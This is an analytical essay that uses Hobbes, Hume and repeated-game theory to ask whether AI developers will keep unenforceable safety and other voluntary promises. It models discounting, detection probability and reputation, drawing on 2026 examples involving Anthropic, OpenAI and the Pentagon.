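# Reputation or disposition: judging whether an AI developer will keep a promise

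## Why keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

A promise is unenforceable if no court or other authority will compel the promisor, the party who makes it, to keep it. Friends make such promises when they agree to help each other move house, governments when they sign treaties that no court can enforce, and companies when they announce standards for their own conduct. The promisee, the party who receives the promise, has to judge in advance whether the promisor will still keep it once doing so becomes burdensome.

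A promisor might keep an unenforceable promise for two main reasons. It may want to protect its reputation, since people who learn of a breach stop trusting it and may refuse to deal with it again. Or it may have a disposition to keep its word, meaning a settled tendency to do so even when a breach would benefit it more. Reputation and disposition usually lead to the same conduct, but they can lead to different conduct when a breach would go unpunished.

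AI developers have made many promises that nobody can enforce. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety practices with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). President Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). One view is that a developer will keep such a promise as long as its word is worth something to it, so there is no point in asking about its character. The philosopher David Gauthier and proponents of functional decision theory would disagree, because they hold that a rational agent can have reason to keep a promise that reputation does not protect. Functional decision theory is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure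 runs or someone predicts it.

### The Foole and the two farmers

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that words alone are too weak to hold people to their covenants, his term for agreements in which at least one side is to perform later. He could imagine only two things that might make words more binding: fear of the consequences of breaking them, and pride in appearing not to need to break them. He thought such pride "too rarely found to be presumed on", especially among people who pursue wealth or command.

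Hobbes then had a character he called the Foole argue against keeping covenants. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust, but he denies that breaking one is always unreasonable. If the other side has already performed, or some power will make it perform, the Foole is sure of what he bargained for and would only lose by keeping his own part. He presses the point hardest where the gain is so large that he could afterwards ignore other people's reproaches and power, as when a man seizes a kingdom.

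Hobbes replied that breaking a covenant is a bad bet even when it happens to turn out well. Nobody survives in a dangerous world without allies, and allies will accept a known covenant-breaker only by mistake, which a sensible person doesn't count on. The usurper who gained the kingdom could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and his success teaches others to do the same to him.

This argument depends on the odds of being discovered. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, quotes Gregory Kavka's objection that if discovery is unlikely enough and the gain large enough, it will be rational to break the covenant. Robson also distinguishes kinds of Fool that Hobbes treats as one. An overt Fool announces that he breaks covenants when it suits him, so nobody deals with him again, while a covert Fool keeps this quiet. A short-term Fool, like the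 man in Robson's example who has three months to live and can cheat on a contract undetected, has hardly any future dealings to lose. Hobbes's reply works well against the overt Fool but badly against a covert one who has little time left.

The Foole's reasoning also does damage before anyone acts on it. David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), imagined two farmers. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow, so we would both gain if I helped you now and you helped me afterwards. But neither of us feels any kindness for the other. I expect that once your corn is in, you will have no reason to help me, so I leave you to work alone, you do the same to me, and we both lose our harvests. Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, treats this as the Foole's problem seen by the person who must decide whether to help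 first. I foresee that you, once helped, will be in the Foole's position. You lose your harvest without having cheated anyone, because you could not convince me that you would return my help.

Hume's solution was the promise itself. A person who promises in a recognised form of words accepts the penalty of "never being trusted again" if he fails, which gives him a motive he did not have before. Self-interest is therefore the first obligation to keep promises, and a moral sentiment joins it later, with help from education and politicians. This makes the disposition to keep promises a by-product of self-interest, which is awkward for anyone who wants to treat disposition as a separate reason for trust. But people who learned honesty because it usually served their interests may stay honest when it does not.

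### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes Claudia and Laura, who have exchanged promises. In each cell below, Claudia's payoff comes first and a higher number is better.

| | Laura performs | Laura breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claudia performs** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
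| **Claudia breaks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Laura keeps her promise, Claudia gets 3 by breaking hers and 2 by keeping it. If Laura breaks her promise, Claudia gets 1 by breaking hers and 0 by keeping it. Claudia does better by breaking her promise whatever Laura does, and the same is true for Laura. So both break their promises and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by keeping them. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The table describes a one-shot game, which the parties play only once and which doesn't affect any later dealings.

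The farmers move in turn, but this does not help them. Suppose Claudia goes first and performs. Laura then chooses between 2 and 3, and takes 3. Claudia foresees this, and since she would get 0 by performing and 1 by refusing, she refuses. Exchanging promises does not help either, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit made the same point with two soldiers who must each decide whether to stay at their mortars or flee. A pledge to stay is not credible. They need something that keeps them at their posts as a chain would, and she thought that moral norms, including a readiness to punish those who break them, do this.

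A party can fail to keep an agreement without cheating. In what Kavka called an offensive violation, a party unexpectedly breaks faith with someone who has performed or is going to. In a defensive violation, a party refuses to perform for someone who has already broken the agreement or can no longer reasonably expect performance. Hobbes and the Foole disagree only about offensive violations, since nobody in the dispute thinks that people must let themselves be exploited.

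The distinction is easy to abuse. A developer that drops a safeguard because a rival has dropped the same one will call the step defensive, and may be right. Hobbes argued that fear excuses a party only if it comes from something that arose after the agreement, because whatever did not stop a person from promising should not excuse that person from performing. By that standard, a developer that made its promise during a race cannot later use the race itself as an excuse. It would need to point to something new that a rival did.

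### Three replies to the Foole

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the answers to the Foole into three groups. One group appeals to internal penalties. Plato thought that injustice corrupts the soul, Aquinas added punishment in the afterlife, and Henry Sidgwick pointed to the pain of a bad conscience. In the table, Laura gains 3 − 2 = 1 by cheating Claudia, so performing is the better choice if her guilt would outweigh that gain. If Claudia knows this about Laura, she can safely go first, even if Claudia would feel no guilt herself. Robson adds that the first few breaches hurt a great deal, and that a person who grows numb to the hurt will break more covenants and so run a higher risk of getting caught. This reply works only if guilt is strong enough, and in many people it plainly is not. In a company, moreover, only the people who work there can feel guilt.

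Hobbes and Hume appealed to sanctions by others. Here the Foole's mistake is to look at one dealing in isolation when he is playing a repeated game, in which the same situation recurs and choices can depend on what happened before. The economist Robert Sugden wrote down a simple rule for such a community, which is to perform with innocent partners and refuse guilty ones. The guilty are those who have committed an offensive violation against an innocent partner. Under this rule Laura still gains 1 by cheating today, but in every later dealing she gets 1 where she would have had 2. If she expects enough later dealings, she loses more than she gains by cheating, which is the basic idea behind the folk theorem about patient players. But Sugden's rule is one of a great many stable patterns, and in some of the others people cheat and get away with it. It also requires that people can tell the guilty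 from the innocent. Vanderschraaf concludes that the warnings in *Leviathan* and the *Treatise* are compelling only in a community organised well enough to make the identity of cheats common knowledge.

Gauthier and Edward McClennen instead proposed a revised theory of rational choice. They keep the payoffs and the number of rounds the same, but dispute the assumption that a rational person takes the best-paying action on each occasion. Gauthier's constrained maximizer, for instance, cooperates with those expected to cooperate, even when defecting would pay more. Critics have asked how anyone can bind herself in this way, and how others could tell that she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this the least influential of the approaches, though that doesn't settle whether the argument is sound.

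The two rival explanations compared here are sanctions by others and the revised theory of rational choice. Guilt mainly complicates the comparison, because someone who keeps an unwatched promise may do so to avoid a bad conscience, without holding any unusual view of rationality.

### The redundancy claim

The claim that reputation makes the rest unnecessary can mean that reputation is enough to explain why people keep promises, or that it is enough to justify keeping them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between explanatory and justificatory uses of game theory in ethics. People who argue about the claim often switch between the two meanings.

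On the explanatory version, reputation explains why people and companies keep the promises they do. It implies that they would stop keeping them if a breach put no future dealings at risk. This would be refuted if promisors regularly kept burdensome promises when nobody who could withdraw trust would have learned of a breach, or when no dealings remained to lose. A single case would not be enough, because promisors misjudge who is watching and carry habits from places where somebody usually is. Even many such cases would not show that Gauthier was right, since guilt could also produce them.

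On the justificatory version, reputation is the only reason a rational promisor has to perform, so the Foole is correct in cases where reputation gives no reason. Observing behaviour cannot refute this claim. A woman who repays a secret debt to a dying man, for example, may be admirable but is imprudent by this standard. Refuting the claim requires an argument that a rational promisor would perform in some case where reputation gives no reason to. That argument must rest on a standard of rationality that a defender of the claim has grounds to accept, or it assumes its conclusion.

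Either version can be true without the other. People might keep unwatched promises out of sentiment, without a good reason, or they might keep only the watched ones and overlook a good reason to keep the rest. The explanatory version matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a developer, because they need to know what the developer will do. The justificatory version matters to the extent that promisors act on what they believe to be rational.

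A record of kept promises is weaker evidence about disposition than it looks. Hobbes distinguished just persons from just actions, and held that an unrighteous man who acts, or refrains from acting, out of fear is guiltless but does not become righteous. Similarly, a developer that kept its word when doing so was in its interest has shown that it can recognise its own interest. Its record can reveal more than that only where it stood to gain by breaking a promise.

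### What AI developers have promised, and to whom

The best-known promises to the public are developers' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release more dangerous models. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes the three main ones, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as voluntary pledges that each developer writes, grades and can revise itself. In March 2026, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI also pledged that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* notes that this pledge has no legal force.

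Duball reports that the six signatories of the September accord promised the US government internal controls that monitor what their models can do, outside audits, and an independent board committee to review progress. Developers have made fewer promises to rivals. The clearest is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Developers also promise resources to staff, as when OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023. They make promises to investors too, but many of those are enforceable under securities law. Anthropic has even promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the models it has publicly released.

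These promisees differ in what they can do about a breach. A government can legislate or cancel contracts, and staff can resign. A household can hardly tell whether a data center raised its bill, and a retired model can do nothing. It can also be unclear what counts as a breach. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A developer that rewrites its policy before acting against the old text, as Anthropic has done with parts of its own, has not obviously committed an offensive violation in Kavka's sense, but people who relied on the old text may still feel cheated.

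Reputation can hold a developer to any of these promises only under several conditions. The future must be worth more to the developer than the gain from breaking the promise. Those who could punish a breach must be able to see it. There must be no last round after which good conduct brings no reward, and no race whose winner could disregard everyone else, as the Foole hoped to do with his kingdom. The promise must also fall due while the promisee can still respond. A disposition to keep faith adds nothing when all these conditions hold. If one fails, we need to ask whether Gauthier's argument or functional decision theory can supply the missing reason to keep the promise, and whether people, companies and AI developers in fact keep their word without it.

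## Is the future worth more than the gain from breaking the promise?

A promisor that cares only about its own payoff will compare the immediate gain from breaking a promise with the later loss from no longer being trusted. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 to the promisor in each period, such as a month or a year. The gain from breach, g, is in the same unit, so g = 4 means a breach is worth four periods of trust. Assume for now that everyone learns of the breach and nobody trusts the promisor again, so it gets 0 in every later period.

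Later payoffs count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff one period ahead is worth now. If δ is 0.9, a dollar due next period is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar due the period after that is worth 81 cents. A promisor that always keeps its word therefore expects

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A promisor that breaks its word today gets 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise pays if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + g. Taking 1 from each side gives δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which sets the value of all future trust against the gain from the breach. Solving for δ gives the threshold:

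δ ≥ g/(g + 1).

In the game between Claudia and Laura, Laura gains 1 by cheating once and loses 1 in every later dealing, so g is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, finds the same threshold for two prisoners who each earn 5 a round by cooperating, or 10 once by betraying the other and 0 in every later round. He remarks that only extremely impatient players would be tempted to betray. A player needs more patience to resist a bigger gain. The threshold is 0.90 when g is 9 and 0.99 when g is 99.

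### Impatience and the chance of an ending

A promisor may give little weight to the future because it is impatient, or because it doubts that the relationship will last. Its patience, β, is the amount it would accept now in place of a certain payoff of 1 next period, and h is the chance that the relationship ends before then, perhaps because the promisor goes bankrupt or the promisee no longer needs it. A payoff of 1 next period arrives with probability 1 − h, so it is worth β(1 − h) today. A payoff of 1 two periods ahead is worth β²(1 − h)², because the relationship has to survive twice and the promisor discounts twice. The earlier calculation therefore still holds, with δ = β(1 − h).

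Only the product of β and 1 − h matters. A perfectly patient company with a 4% chance of collapse each quarter has exactly as much reason to keep its word as a company that is certain to survive but values next quarter's money at 96 cents on the dollar. Rasmusen points out that a constant chance of ending does not create a last round. However long the game has already run, the players expect as many further rounds as they did at the start. (A known end date is far more damaging.)

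Suppose an AI developer has promised to let outside testers examine each new model before release. Each period is a quarter of a year, with β = 0.97 and h = 0.01. Impatience alone reduces the value of a dollar due in a year to about 89 cents, and the relationship has roughly a 4% chance of ending within the year. Multiplying 0.97 by 0.99 gives a δ of about 0.96. If skipping the tests would gain the developer four quarters' worth of trust, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. δ is well above that, so the developer keeps its promise. Its future trust is worth δ/(1 − δ), or about 24 quarters, so a breach would have to gain it about six years' worth of trust to be worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that g and h stay fixed, which they would not in a race between developers.

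### How much punishment is enough?

The calculation assumes that promisees follow a trigger strategy: they cooperate until they see a breach, and then they withdraw. In the harshest version, called the grim strategy, they never return. Real customers are seldom so unforgiving, but in this example a temporary withdrawal can be enough to deter a breach. If customers stayed away for five quarters, the developer would lose about 4.4, which is more than it would gain by breaking its promise. If they returned after four quarters, it would lose only about 3.6 and would break the promise. Permanently losing a sixth of the value of being trusted would also be just enough to deter it.

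Withdrawing trust usually hurts the promisee too, because it loses dealings it valued. Rasmusen mentions that in 1988 the Soviet Union paid off a tsarist debt about 70 years old to dissuade the Swiss authorities from blocking a new bond issue. The issue would have benefited both sides, and it is not obvious why the Swiss should have cared so much about the old debt. A trigger strategy makes the threat to withdraw trust credible because each side's conduct after a breach is in its own interest. The promisee expects more breaches, so it does better by refusing to deal, and a promisor that expects refusal has no reason to behave well.

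### What the folk theorem proves

The threshold is a special case of a general result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by switching while the others stay as they are. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) showed that if players discount the future little enough, they can sustain in the repeated game any outcome that gives every player more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game does. They do this by going back to the one-shot equilibrium forever after any deviation. Claudia and Laura both prefer mutual performance to mutual breach, so they can sustain it in this way.

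Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result by using a lower benchmark, the payoff a player can secure even when all the others try to keep that payoff low. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than this. They punish a deviator for a limited time and then return to the original pattern, and anyone who fails to take part in the punishment is punished next.

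The theorem assumes that players are patient enough, that the chance of the game ending in any round is small enough, and that players can see what the others did. With three or more players, it must also be possible to reward and punish them separately, since otherwise nobody could hurt the deviator without hurting the punishers as much. For example, a government that runs its own systems on a developer's models can hardly cut off the developer without disrupting itself.

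The folk theorem shows only that cooperation is possible between patient people. Both sides keeping their promises is one equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma but, as Rasmusen says, so is "practically anything else", including permanent betrayal. Two patient people who would both gain from trust can distrust each other for ever if each expects the other to cheat whatever happens.

Patient players can also tolerate cheating. Suppose Laura cheats Claudia in every fourth dealing, and both understand this arrangement. Claudia gets 2, 2, 2 and then 0, an average of 1.5, while Laura averages 2.25. If either departs from the pattern, both break every later promise and get 1 each time. With δ at 0.96, Claudia does better by tolerating the cheating than by ending the relationship. Customers who notice a company occasionally dropping a commitment but keep buying from it may be in a similar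 position.

If δ is below g/(g + 1), even permanent and universal distrust would not deter a breach, so reputation cannot be what keeps the promise. If δ is above that threshold, reputation could support the promise, provided that people respond to breaches in the right way. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, defection in every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below one half, but many others, including cooperation, appear at exactly one half.

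### What selects the equilibrium?

The explanatory version of the redundancy claim is weaker because there are multiple equilibria. The value of future dealings can explain why a promise was kept, but the same theory with the same numbers could also explain why it was broken, if the parties were in a different equilibrium. A complete explanation must also include a reason why people ended up in the equilibrium with trust.

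Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate the gap with a firm that meets a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a standard product or a customised one, which is worth buying only if effort is high. A patient firm can end up with any average payoff from 1, where customers never trust it, to 2, where it nearly always makes the effort and customers rely on it. The firm's history does not narrow this range, because the game ahead is always the same as the game at the start. However often the firm has made the effort, the theory gives customers no more reason to expect high effort now than they had at the start. This is odd for a theory of reputation, since a reputation ordinarily leads people to expect past behaviour to continue.

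One repair is to assume that customers see a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, a player that always acts in a fixed way, here by making a high effort whatever the payoff. If an ordinary firm copies this behaviour, customers who expect low effort are repeatedly surprised, and each surprise makes them think it more likely that the firm is a commitment type. Eventually they buy the customised product. A patient firm can always follow this route, so no equilibrium remains in which its average payoff is close to 1. But the repair works only if customers believe that some firms might be disposed to make the effort even if it did not pay. Few firms need to be like that, and this one need not be, but anyone who uses this model to defend the redundancy claim must accept that disposition plays some part in the explanation.

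A defender can reply that convention and history select the equilibrium, and that neither has anything to do with character. Hume's recognised form of words is such a convention. Once a community refuses to deal with anyone who says "I promise" and then fails to perform, each member has a reason to do the same, given that the others do. Rasmusen likewise suggests that an industry's history may explain which firms enjoy the profits of a good name. He cites Richard Schmalensee's work on pioneering brands, which can keep a large market share because consumers don't bother to investigate new ones.

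This reply is convincing in long-established trades. Merchants who have always refused credit to defaulters will probably keep refusing it, so a newcomer can see what they would lose by defaulting. But the conventions around AI developers' safety promises are only a few years old, and customers, staff and governments have not decided what counts as a breach or how to respond to one. Someone deciding whether to rely on such a promise needs evidence of how these groups actually respond, which the value of the developer's future business does not provide.

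### Firms with something to lose

Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why companies keep promises about quality. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market without courts where buyers discover a product's quality only after paying for it. Buyers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all its future sales of high-quality goods. Klein and Leffler also assumed that managers "place no value on honesty per se".

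Even perfect communication among buyers is not enough to keep a firm honest. In a fully competitive market, the price falls until it just covers the cost of production, so a firm earns nothing extra from future sales and loses nothing if they disappear. It will cheat, and buyers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality. A firm will therefore stay honest only if the price is above cost. Suppose a good version of a product costs $100 to make, a bad version costs nothing, and the price is $105. An honest firm earns $5 a period on each unit, while a cheat also keeps the $100 it should have spent. That makes g equal to 20 and the threshold about 0.95, so a firm with the δ of the running example stays honest. At a price of $102, g rises to 50 and the threshold to 0.98, and the same firm cheats.

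Klein and Leffler compared the price premium to "protection money". Competitors want a share of it. They can't win customers by cutting prices, because buyers would suspect bad quality, so they spend on things that become worthless if a firm loses its good name, such as an expensive sign, an advertising campaign, or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, and buyers can see it even when they can't see the firm's costs. A firm with growing sales can manage with a smaller margin, because it has more future business to protect.

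This model shows how far reputation alone can lead a company to keep its promises. Klein and Leffler assume that managers are indifferent to honesty, so the model cannot show that real managers are. It also shows why size is a poor guide to reliability. A huge company with thin profits on the business that depends on its word may have less to lose by breaking a promise than a small one with large profits.

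Jonathan Levin, in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), applied similar reasoning to informal agreements inside firms. In his model, an employer promises a bonus for good work that no court could assess. Once the work is done, the employer is tempted not to pay, and the worker may be tempted to refuse an agreed pay cut after bad work. Levin showed that the amount the two can leave to good faith cannot exceed the discounted value of everything their relationship will produce in future beyond what they would get apart. The limit depends on their combined gains because they can adjust the basic wage to give more of those gains to whichever side is more tempted to cheat.

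A similar limit applies to how many promises one reputation can support. The developer in the running example has future trust worth about 24. Suppose it has made several promises, breaking each would gain it 4, and breaking any one would end all trust. Once it broke one, it would lose nothing more by breaking the rest. Breaking six promises would gain it 24 in total, just under what it would lose, but breaking seven would gain it 28, so it would break all seven. A developer that keeps adding voluntary commitments without increasing the value of its reputation makes all of them less reliable.

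The result changes if promisees respond separately. If all of a company's workers lose faith when it cheats one of them, it stands to lose the whole workforce's goodwill by breaking any one promise. If the others don't react, it can cheat a small group and lose only that group's goodwill. In practice, the promisee often doesn't know how much the relationship is worth to the other side, and so has to guess which promises the other side would gain from breaking.

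### What an AI developer stands to lose

For an AI developer, the 1 in the formula is the difference between what it earns in a quarter while people trust its promises and what it would earn if they knew it broke them. This can be far less than its revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. Suppose a company of that size could gain $4 billion by breaking a safety promise. If $1 billion of its quarterly income depended on its reputation for keeping promises, g would be 4, as in the running example. If only $100 million did, g would be 40 and the threshold 0.976, and a developer with a δ of 0.96 would break the promise. The answer depends on how many customers, recruits and officials would change their behaviour after a broken promise.

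Customers can switch quickly. In late February 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on military use of its model Claude, and OpenAI took over a contract worth up to $200 million. The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day on 28 February and averaged about three times their earlier rate over the four days to 3 March. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). But ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

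These users were reacting to an unpopular contract. OpenAI had not broken a promise to them, so the episode is only indirect evidence about how users would respond to a breach. It does show that some people will leave a developer on principle when they can easily download a similar product. But a few days of uninstalls is far less than what would deter a breach in the running example, which is five quarters of complete distrust or the permanent loss of a sixth of the value of trust.

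Anthropic's own conduct that week is a closer test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite of its safety framework that changed earlier pledges, took effect on 24 February, four days before Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads. If customers minded the rewrite, the download figures don't show it. Neither does the company's later revenue, which grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz considers that slow by Anthropic's standards, and blames problems over data retention and models that people liked less than its rivals'. Revenue might have grown faster if the old pledges had stayed in place, and many business customers may never have heard of them. Even so, these figures show little sign of a large group of buyers who pay Anthropic for keeping its safety promises.

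Staff probably care more, and a developer that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has reason to worry about losing them. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI, and resigned within the year. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he accused both Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence and said that neither was acting responsibly. This fits the model, since Anthropic's reputation attracted him and he left when he stopped believing in it. But this is one resignation, over the company's general direction rather than a particular broken promise, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's comments without leaving.

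Governments can do more damage than either group, but sometimes they do it to developers that keep their word. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about 1% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, but the Pentagon also blacklisted the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering listed both the Pentagon dispute and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. Companies list many risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry is weak evidence of how large the danger is. Anthropic had kept to its stated limits, which won it app users but lost it a government customer. A developer that expects the same treatment would have to subtract the damage a government could do from the value of its good reputation elsewhere.

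## Would a breach be seen by those who could punish it?

The calculation so far assumed that everyone learns of a breach at once. Now let q, the detection probability, be the chance that a breach becomes known to everyone who could withdraw trust. With probability 1 − q nobody reacts, and the promisor carries on as before. It still gains g by breaking its promise, but it loses its future trust, worth δ/(1 − δ), only with probability q. Keeping the promise therefore pays if qδ/(1 − δ) is at least g, which gives a new threshold:

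δ ≥ g/(g + q).

If q is 1, this is the old threshold. If q is 0, no amount of patience is enough.

The developer in the running example has a g of 4, a δ of about 0.96 and future trust worth about 24 quarters. If there is a one-in-four chance that people will learn it skipped the outside tests, it expects to lose about 6 by skipping them. The threshold for δ is then 0.94, so the developer keeps its promise, but only narrowly. If the chance is one in ten, it expects to lose only 2.4, the threshold rises to 0.98, and it skips the tests. It breaks even when the chance of detection is about 17%.

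Slow discovery weakens the deterrent too. Suppose breaches are always discovered, but only after two years. Skipping one test would still leave the developer worse off, since it would gain 4 and later lose about 18. But if it skipped the tests in all eight quarters before anyone found out, it would gain about 28 and lose the same 18.

### Public announcements and gossip

Vanderschraaf derived this threshold from a game that fits Hobbes's and Hume's accounts better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In his Covenant Game, each player can perform, double-cross the other, or boycott (refuse to deal at all). If both perform, each gets 1. If one double-crosses a partner who performs, the double-crosser gets 1 + g and the partner takes a loss. If either boycotts, both get 0.

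Hobbes and Hume expected people to shun a cheat, and the option to boycott lets players do this. It also makes cheating easier to recognise. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish a cheat only by cheating in return, so a bystander who sees one player cheat another can't tell an offence from a punishment. In the Covenant Game, players can punish by boycotting instead, so double-crossing is always an offence.

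In the equilibrium Vanderschraaf describes, players follow Sugden's rule of performing only with the innocent, and anyone who deals with a guilty player becomes guilty too. After each offence there is a probability q that everyone hears a public announcement naming the offender. If no announcement comes, everyone goes on dealing with the cheat. Even the person he cheated does so, because if she boycotted him on her own, the others might hear an announcement that she was guilty. The full formula also allows for players who find a partner only some of the time. With q at 0.25, a developer that found a customer in only half of all quarters would need a δ of about 0.97 to keep its promise. The developer in the running example has a lower δ, so it would break its promise.

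A victim has more reason to punish a cheat when the cheat's identity is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Refusing to deal with a cheat means giving up the benefits of the deal, and it does him little harm unless others refuse too. A customer who privately discovers that a developer skipped a test may keep buying from it, because she has no reason to expect anyone else to leave.

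Vanderschraaf tested whether gossip is a good enough substitute for public announcements by adapting an earlier computer model by Gaylord and D'Andria, in which people wander over a 50-by-50 grid. People occupied 70% of the cells, and any two who came face to face played the Covenant Game. Half of them were Humeans, who performed with anyone not on their personal blacklist, and half were Fooles. Humeans swapped blacklists with the people they dealt with. At first the Fooles cheated almost everyone they met and passed on only true information. Word of them spread quickly, and over 500 rounds they did much worse than the Humeans.

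Vanderschraaf then made the Fooles slightly cleverer by having them cheat only a third of the time and add their victims' names to the blacklists they passed on. Humeans began to shun innocent people, and the Fooles did better on average throughout the 500 rounds. In longer runs, Fooles who cheated three quarters of the time lost their lead by about round 600. Humeans also eventually overtook the Fooles when three quarters of the population were Humeans, but fell steadily further behind when only a quarter were. When 95% of the population were Fooles, even Fooles who never lied came out ahead.

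The simulations changed two things at once, so they don't show how much of the Fooles' success came from lying and how much from cheating less often. Also, nobody on the grid checks accusations or changes strategy. But the basic difficulty is realistic, because a company accused of breaking a promise can cast doubt on its accuser, and outsiders who hear both stories may not know which of the two to avoid.

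### A Foole with a magic ring

In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to kill the king and take his throne. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) gives this ring to Hobbes's Foole. The ring also lets the Foole impersonate other people, so that they get the blame when he cheats. Reputation seems to give him no reason to keep his word.

Vanderschraaf offers two possible reasons for a Foole to be honest even with a ring that hides his cheating. First, the ring might stop working. If people forgive ordinary cheats who make amends, but never forgive anyone who has used a ring, a high enough chance of exposure makes honesty the better choice for a patient Foole. Second, victims who can't identify the cheat might stop dealing with anybody. Each hidden offence then risks setting off distrust that spreads until the Foole has no partners either.

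Vanderschraaf considers both replies inconclusive, because the Foole has no particular reason to expect people to be so unforgiving. The appeal to general distrust also requires victims to know that somebody cheated them. Someone whose purse vanishes knows there is a thief around, but the customers of a developer that secretly skipped a test will notice nothing unless the model later does harm. Even if they lost faith in AI developers generally, the guilty company would share the damage with its rivals.

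### Promises that turn out to be impossible

Sometimes a promisor can't keep its promise, and outsiders may be unable to tell this from cheating. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a firm that learns its costs each period, announces what it intends to do, and then acts. An honest firm announces whatever suits it but keeps its word whenever it can. An opportunistic firm announces and does whatever benefits it most. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its earlier ones, but not its costs or which actions were available to it.

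A reputation for honesty can be worth more than one for high quality. In one example, a firm whose customers trust it earns 1 by supplying high quality when its costs are low and loses 1 by doing so when they are high. Each happens half the time, so a firm that always supplies high quality averages 0. An honest firm can promise high quality when its costs are low and admit to low quality when they are high. Customers then stay away in the high-cost periods and the firm earns nothing, so it averages 0.5 overall.

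The firm can be sure of roughly this payoff only if customers think that some actions may occasionally be impossible for it. The working-paper version of *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) describes what can happen if customers know that the firm can always supply either quality. They treat a promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist and ignore it. An honest firm therefore has no reason to make such a promise, so nothing corrects the customers' belief.

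A little uncertainty solves this problem for the firm. Suppose an inspector's visit forces the firm to supply high quality on some days, and staff illness prevents it on others. Honest firms will then sometimes promise high quality, so customers can't dismiss the promise outright. If they doubt it and the firm keeps it, they become more confident that the firm is honest. A patient firm, honest or opportunistic, can therefore earn almost as much as if it could bind itself to its announcements.

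However, when the firm makes a promise, it must nearly always know what it will be able to do. In 1992 Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, and then losses in its new foreign operations unexpectedly wiped out the surplus. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it promises a safety test that nobody yet knows how to run. It may later say truthfully that the test was impossible, but an opportunist would say the same.

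Fudenberg and colleagues show that their result holds even when the record contains errors, as long as it still gives some information about whether the firm kept its word. Like Mailath and Samuelson's model with commitment types, the result requires customers to believe from the start that the firm might be honest.

### Why a good name wears away

Imperfect information does more damage to a reputation over time. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest in a one-shot game if others observe that conduct imperfectly. If the player is in fact self-interested, the others eventually find out.

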